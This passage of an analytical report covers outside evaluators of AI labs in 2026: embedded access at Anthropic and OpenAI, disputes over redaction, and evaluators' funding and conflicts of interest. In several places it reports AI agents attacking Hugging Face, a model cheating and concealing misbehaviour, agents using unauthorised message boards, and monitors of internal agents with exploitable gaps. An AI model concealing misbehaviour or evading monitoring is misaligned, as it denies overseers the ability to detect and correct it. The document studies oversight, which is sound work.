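METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before then. The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for this. About 95% of the agents involved were running on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

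METR ran such a test on GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results about two weeks before the attack began. It reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed this and shared information about it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these problems, it would probably detect more dangerous ones. The attack then lasted several days. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, which METR's June report does not mention. METR's judgement now looks too generous, although it had also warned that models might learn to evade monitoring and that ordinary pre-release tests could not check for this without deep access to a lab's internal systems.

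Testing before release still makes sense for some risks. The risk that members of the public will use a model to make a biological weapon grows sharply on the day they get access, so SecureBio's tests come at a useful time. METR's assessments of whole companies can take place at any time, so they are better suited to the risk that a lab will lose control of its own agents, which begins when staff first let those agents run. METR now sometimes treats its own pre-release tests as weaker evidence than its other work. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information, which it made as Anthropic was beginning to give a METR team access like an employee's.

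More access will not settle what evaluators should check, however. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An evaluator with complete access to an AI lab would still have to decide what counts as safe enough, without the established rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts.

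## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In September 2026, soon after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. By the start of December, METR had completed a long assessment at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. These evaluators can learn far more than testers who only query a model, but the companies still control much of what the evaluators can tell the public.

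### The September pledges and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow down. He wanted every frontier lab to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals joined. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and compared the plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

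OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI as wanting them to have "editorial independence".

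Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A lab could keep that promise while giving evaluators much less than employee-like access. This difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its first agreements as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

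Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out why outside evaluators want to work inside the labs. Unreleased models can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack had shown. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where agents run, and a tester who receives only a finished model cannot examine those procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument applies no matter who does the evaluating.

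### The dispute over publication

By October the labs and the evaluators were negotiating how contracts would define editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

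The fear is reasonable, since someone who has spent three months working with a lab's training records knows things a competitor would pay for. But few organisations can do this work. A ban on whole organisations, and not just individuals, would have prevented METR from working with both companies, which it has since agreed to do.

A lab's trade secret may also be the best evidence about risk, which makes the evaluators' work difficult. Another person, with knowledge of past dealings with the labs, told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a training method that got the same performance from half the computing power would be valuable to rivals, but it would also be evidence of how quickly the lab might reach a dangerous capability. The lab can therefore have an honest commercial reason to remove the fact that a warning is based on.

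*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and findings and what to publish. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which labs let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that description is right, the contract gives evaluators more freedom than any agreement they have since described.

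The agreements the labs later signed are better evidence of what they would accept than the accounts of the talks, which come from anonymous people and describe a position that was changing within days. Anthropic's reply is on the record, however, and it falls short of Amodei's promise. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, even if Anthropic means it to be temporary.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

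On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors can, and they work on company hardware in company offices. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

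Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

METR takes no fee from Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, is being paid by Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, and said in the same announcement that this is not how payment should work. Accenture is so large that one client's fee would hardly make it dependent, so the arrangement may be within Anthropic's rule. But a consultancy still has a commercial reason to keep a client happy. If Faculty also counts as a new firm, Anthropic can approve its reports as well as pay for them. A reassuring report on those terms would deserve less weight than the same report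 from METR.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is its first large study from inside Anthropic and examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it in detail, including the terms and the main figures. METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

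That comes to about 28 weeks of one person's work, nearly eight times what METR's three investigators had in their six days at OpenAI. But the study was about four-fifths complete when Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so it is only partly a test of that access.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth in two periods:

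acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, the index rose nearly twice as much over the past year as it would have at the old rate. The index's units are arbitrary, but they cancel when one rate is divided by the other. If the scale stretches towards the top, however, recent gains would look larger than earlier ones, which would inflate the result. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes such a distortion harder to rule out.

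The confidence interval understates how much the estimate depends on the choice of method. When METR varied its analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

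METR judges that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that not all of them agreed. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction is important because METR is uncertain how these scores relate to broader ability. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, two with nearly equal index scores differed by 17 points, which is a good reason to share METR's doubt.

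METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. Even if 80% is exactly right, the size of AI's contribution depends on how much Anthropic's pace of progress has increased. If the pace has doubled, the extra progress equals the old rate, and AI contributes 0.8 times that rate. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI contributes 0.24 times the old rate, and if it is three times the old one, AI contributes 1.6 times the old rate.

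METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025. According to the interviews, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". On this evidence, AI is mainly making Anthropic's researchers faster, and people are still doing essential parts of the work.

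### What Anthropic removed from the report

The redaction terms were the same as in METR's companion review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose the cuts and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR had published this approach to transparency on 14 October.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power),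 and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says its descriptions cover every cut that mattered to its conclusions, though some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Readers can thus see the estimate of 1.9 and how much it changes under other assumptions. They have less information about the 80% figure. To judge how much of the credit belongs to AI, they would want to know which research steps used to be slow and what made them faster, but Anthropic removed the details of bottlenecks, among other things.

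An honest and competent evaluator does not fully solve this problem. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. A trustworthy witness might have been enough if the evidence had been clear, but other experts might read ambiguous evidence differently, and the redactions prevent them from trying. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Cotra, a METR staff member, had argued more broadly in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

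These redactions are consistent with Amodei's pledge only if it is read narrowly. Anthropic let METR publish its key findings, and the pledge of no editorial control covered findings, not the evidence for them. But sceptical readers have much less reason to accept a conclusion when they can't see the evidence.

Some of the secrecy may also have been avoidable. Later in November OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz called this "an excellent sign". The release shows that a leading lab can publish some evidence of its rate of progress, which outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. It does not prove that Anthropic removed too much, because the two companies' data may not be equally sensitive.

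### OpenAI's first four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
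| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run; METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, with their raw reasoning |

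OpenAI will let METR look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to a further assessment of those monitors, which watch its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring system inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

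Goodfire's role least resembles independent measurement because its main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work but welcomes the research.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's refusals and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.

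The most restrictive condition bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though it will have access to at least one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model of this kind. If Transluce found warning signs in a similar model during its six weeks, its report could not disclose them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) strongly emphasizes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. The paper calls this "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable.

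A separate rule covers what Apollo learns from conversations. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If the records showed nothing and OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish the facts that are hardest to find in documents.

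Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

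That last rule is probably the most damaging, because an employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know about the conversation. Von Arx's point about Slack is also strong. Evaluators can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists, but by reading everyday messages they could find problems they had not thought to look for.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This may be true of the systems each assessor will examine, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce and OpenAI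 have agreed to attempt a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Anthropic has so far come closer to meeting its pledge on access, since METR's six staff can use nearly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk team. OpenAI's redaction terms look somewhat milder on paper, because Transluce and Apollo describe OpenAI's right as one to request cuts, not to make them unilaterally. Nobody can yet tell whether these terms will leave more evidence in the published reports.

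### Whether access that a lab can withdraw is a check

Gyges argued in September, before METR had published its assessment, that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay's most serious charge is that METR has personal and financial ties to people around the company. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges reasons that evaluators who know this will also know they must "play nice".

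The objection about size is partly right. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people were enough to produce a useful, if uncertain, answer to one question about the pace of research, but they could not have done everything in Amodei's pledge, which includes verifying that Anthropic follows its safety practices and reporting incidents. Even if six people worked inside Anthropic, each would have to keep track of hundreds of its employees.

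METR's own assessment illustrates the problem with revocable access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. A bank could not cancel part of a government inspection, so Gyges is right to reject Amodei's comparison with banking supervisors. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

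The claim that evaluators will therefore be gentle fits the record less well. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report, which had argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, with questions that METR considered too coarse, and had counted one missing response as a negative answer. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. When Anthropic planned to revise its report, METR updated its review but advised readers to use the original.

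Three months later Anthropic let METR work inside the company on a much deeper assessment, so METR did not lose its access by publishing a harsh review. This is only one case, though, and METR had agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic might react differently to a finding that one of its models was dangerous.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public risk report with a private version. As Brinsa recounts, the public report acknowledged in August that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was much less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97,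 and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording may have been literally accurate, but it was more reassuring than the company's own analysis supported.

METR could not make Anthropic change that sentence, but it could tell the public about the difference. This is a real check, though a much weaker one than Amodei's comparison implied. METR's right to disclose limits on its work strengthens it, because Anthropic could not drop the compute check without readers finding out. A lab that cares about its reputation will therefore hesitate to interfere over small things. The protection is weakest for the most important findings, because if evaluators found something that could stop a major release or frighten investors, the lab might well prefer the embarrassment of ending the assessment.

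The OpenAI agreements partly address this. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, including those on internal-only models. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. A warning about an unreleased model would therefore reach people who can question the company's executives, but not regulators or the public.

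## Money, staff ties and other dependence compared

An evaluator with good rights to publish may still depend on a lab, or on people who own shares in one, for money, computing power or future jobs for its staff. The table compares seven outside measurers.

| Measurer | Main income | Payments from labs | Free model use and other help | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | None | Free tokens; unreleased models | Free on public models; labs can redact private information and have sometimes had to approve the text |
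| Epoch AI | Grants, mostly from one donor | Contracts for particular projects | Free credits for a test of Grok 4 | Seeks full editorial control; OpenAI restricts who may see most FrontierMath problems |
| Transluce | Donations, partly from lab employees | None for evaluations so far | OpenAI covers the computing costs of its pilot | Editorial control; OpenAI may request cuts |
| Apollo Research | Includes fees for its work | Asks for market rates | Unreleased models | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential evidence |
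| Stanford CRFM | University money, grants and gifts | Built HELM Arabic with Arabic.ai | Permission to query closed models | Publishes HELM's prompts and responses |
| MLCommons | Members, including AI companies | Through membership | Members' staff help write the tests | Providers can keep results out |
| Arena | Investors and sales to labs | Fees for evaluations | Unreleased models for private tests | Labs can withhold scores of unreleased models only |

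### Donations, fees and contracts

METR is funded by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme run from TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had suggested about $15 million for 2026, split equally among three workstreams. Commitments can cover several years, so the $71 million is not annual income. But if each of METR's 35 or so employees costs $700,000 a year including overheads, that sum would fund the current staff for almost three years.

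Donations on this scale mean METR does not need money from AI labs. They probably affect what METR studies more than what it finds, since donors who worry about losing control of AI are more likely to fund work on that danger than on a topic like chatbots' medical advice.

METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks, too little to make it dependent on the EU. But the contract creates a less obvious conflict of interest, because METR is advising a regulator on how to assess companies whose cooperation METR needs.

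Apollo Research accepts payment from AI labs and generally asks its clients to pay market rates. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should follow larger, established industries, in which evaluators earn a fair fee. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from a client outside the contract. These rules remove the most direct incentive to please a client, but an evaluator that depends on fees still has a reason to want the next contract.

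Lab money may soon far exceed the donations. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, though Anthropic's share need not all go to Accenture. Anthropic also concedes in the announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

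### Gifts from lab employees

METR has tightened its rules on donations from lab employees. An earlier fundraising appeal, *FYI*, apparently from 2025, said METR would accept gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR listed this as an example of a conflicting incentive. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

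The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out on the donor's recommendation. Without those words, an Anthropic engineer could put shares into such a fund and recommend a grant to METR. The wording still seems to allow gifts from former employees who have kept their shares and from outside investors in the labs.

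Transluce still accepts gifts from AI developers' employees, which METR now refuses. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. That 38% total would have been within METR's old limit, provided no senior decision-makers were among the donors. Transluce recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models. But if an evaluator gets a third of its revenue from one company's staff, recusing individuals doesn't remove the conflict, because everyone on its payroll benefits from the gifts.

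Transluce is currently assessing OpenAI, so most of this money comes from employees of a rival. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

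There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that Anthropic's employees influence Transluce. OpenAI, which would suffer most from a bias towards Anthropic, chose both assessors after Goodfire had announced Anthropic's investment. A Transluce assessment of Anthropic would be more worrying, because Anthropic, whose employees have donated to Transluce, would benefit from a lenient report and have no reason to complain about it.

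### What free tokens are worth

METR refuses cash from labs but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges points out that tokens are the labs' main product, so accepting millions of dollars' worth of them "is not being 'independent'". METR conceded part of this in its fundraising appeal, listing free model access as another conflicting incentive.

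The money involved now seems a fairly small part of the problem. OpenAI's free credits for the Hugging Face inquiry came to about $400,000, less than 1% of the $71 million that METR has since reported raising. METR could have paid for those credits itself, and it could probably pay for many of its tests of public models too. That would remove a conflict of interest that critics understandably dislike, but it would leave METR less money for staff.

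METR depends on labs for unreleased models and internal records, and more money would not change that. Under Anthropic's own definition, an independent evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. METR meets the financial requirement reasonably well, but a team that works inside Anthropic, on Anthropic's hardware, with access that Anthropic can withdraw, seems less likely to meet the operational one.

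### Twelve African evaluation projects

The best evidence on how control over resources affects independence comes from evaluators with far less money than METR. Adan and colleagues studied African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. From more than 200 candidate sources, they assessed 47 for eligibility and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently coded who controlled each project's design and resources and how independent the African evaluators were, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

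| Control of the design | Control of the resources | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | African | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African | Partly African | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African | External | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Partly African | External | Kenya's part in testing AI agents | Minimal |
| External | External | Joint multilingual safety tests | None |

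The table omits four projects. Two used African data or knowledge, but no African author designed or analysed either study. The other two were critiques or reviews that ran no models.

Projects did not need much computing power to be highly independent. Sunbird, in Uganda, was one of the two best-equipped, but one of its studies used only about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by a foundation grant. The SAfriSenti team had no outside funding and used its institutions' machines along with rented ones. AfroBench tested models in 64 African languages but relied on credits from two providers. IrokoBench had to apply separately to five sources, each with a time limit.

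In these cases, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were never more than partially independent. This result follows partly from the researchers' definitions, and twelve cases are too few for a statistical conclusion. But comparing AfroBench with SAfriSenti suggests that a modest resource an evaluator controls can do more for its independence than a larger one that somebody else can withdraw.

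Poverty explains only part of the pattern. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by government institutes. Canada, a rich country, contributed translation and analysis, but they found no record that it had run any models. The public record does not show whether Canada chose that role. METR is in a similar position when it tests an unreleased model, because it can design the test but the lab decides whether to allow it.

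### Epoch AI's dependence on one donor

Epoch AI controls most of its own resources but gets nearly all its donations from one source. It lists every gift of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts have totaled about $50.1 million since June 2022.

| Donor | Stated gifts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.85 million | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.65 million | 1.3% |
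| Jaan Tallinn | $0.60 million | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $0.40 million | 0.8% |
| Four others | $0.57 million | 1.1% |

Coefficient Giving, a large grant-making organisation, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its latest grant to Epoch, in October 2026, was $22.7 million, about ten times what all the other donors in the table have given combined. Coefficient's share would still be 92% without that grant.

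The 96% is a share only of the gifts whose amounts Epoch discloses. It leaves out Epoch's contracts, small donations and a grant from Schmidt Sciences, but these would have to total nearly $10 million to bring Coefficient's share of Epoch's whole income below 80%.

Coefficient earmarked only about $3.4 million, or 7% of its gifts, for particular purposes, mainly the data centre database. The rest was general support, which leaves Epoch free to choose its topics. Epoch would also have time to look for other donors if Coefficient stopped giving now. But no other donor on the list has given enough to replace it, so Epoch's managers probably consider what Coefficient wants. METR's long list of supporters gives it more protection, though its funding could be similarly concentrated, since the list doesn't include amounts.

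### Coefficient Giving's links to Anthropic

Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, has ties to the companies that Epoch measures. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, most of the roughly $7 billion behind Coefficient's work came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

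Moving the stake into a nonprofit means the couple should not profit personally if Anthropic's value rises. The value still matters, because a higher price would leave more money to give away. There is no evidence that Coefficient has used its grants to protect Anthropic, and Epoch has not spared the company's models in its published tests.

METR has a weaker link to the same donor. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, an American research organisation. If this was part of the $71 million, it was about 14% of the total. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

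Coefficient may soon depend much more on AI wealth. Semafor describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of two organisations expected to channel the money that will follow the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, the annual total would be $37 billion, more than five times what Coefficient has given since it began.

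METR bans gifts "at the direction of" lab employees, but the ban probably would not apply if Anthropic employees give to Coefficient and Coefficient chooses the recipients. The technology site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If that is right, a crash in AI shares would cut evaluators' funding even if no donor wanted to influence them.

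Many of these evaluators remember how suddenly the Future Fund's grants stopped when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Some of those grants were also clawed back. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says this could not happen to gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, but an organisation waiting for its next grant could still lose it.

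### Epoch AI's clients and shares

Epoch has also worked for most of the leading labs. Besides its three projects for OpenAI, it lists a joint report, model evaluations and a FrontierMath test for Google DeepMind, as well as model evaluations for xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. Its other clients include the hedge fund Bridgewater, the British government and METR, which hired it for a software engineering benchmark.

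Epoch defends its paid work by saying that organisations making important decisions about AI can tell it which questions matter. It charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors do not subsidise a company's research, and uses any profit to support its public work. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence and whether the results will be public. These criteria are sensible, but Epoch weighs them rather than treating them as requirements, and it agreed under the FrontierMath contract to keep its sponsor secret.

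Epoch's investments are more unusual. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, and says any gains will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This hedge makes sense because rapid AI progress would probably raise both the value of the shares and the demand for Epoch's estimates.

Epoch publishes estimates of chip use and data centre growth that investors follow, so it may own shares whose prices its findings could affect. The effect on its work is probably small if the holdings are small, but Epoch does not disclose their size. The shares also make Epoch more dependent on AI valuations, because a crash could reduce its savings and its main donor's wealth at the same time. Policymakers would still need good measurements then, if only to find out whether progress had slowed. Transluce has the simpler rule of holding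 no shares in AI developers.

### Shared offices, marriages and job offers

Many people who evaluate AI companies know the people who build the models. METR disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some lab staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

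In the best-known case, the Hugging Face inquiry, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, the investigator was not examining a spouse's organisation, but Christiano and OpenAI may already have been discussing the seat during the inquiry. METR could settle that question by publishing the dates.

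Staff also move between labs and evaluators in both directions. Bak-Coleman gives several examples that AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment did not reveal. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

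The job talks are the most serious of these cases because a future employer can still reward an evaluator. But it is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred, since a finding that AI had doubled the company's pace might both attract investors and strengthen the case for regulating it. METR disclosed the talks with the assessment, which was much better than leaving a critic to discover them, but removing the evaluator from the team would have been better still.

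Scientific journals have dealt with competing interests for decades. PNAS, for example, asks authors about any from the previous 48 months. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reveal recent jobs and consulting without preventing anyone from working.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the broader test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would "have materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. The test covers friendships and job offers that a checklist would miss, but METR applies it to itself, and people are poor judges of how their own friendships look to strangers. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR could easily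 afford this with its present funding.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. This explains the ties well. An evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know which records to ask for, and METR says it must hire people who might otherwise work at a lab. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those of top labs, which should also make its staff less eager to leave for one. But base salaries exclude shares, which at a fast-growing company may be worth more than the salary.

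A small pool of experts does not justify every conflict of interest, though. METR has enough staff to keep someone negotiating with Anthropic off an assessment of Anthropic, and that person could work on another company in the meantime.

### The charge of effective altruism

Some critics worry more about a shared ideology than about ties to the labs. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many followers regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing dangers.

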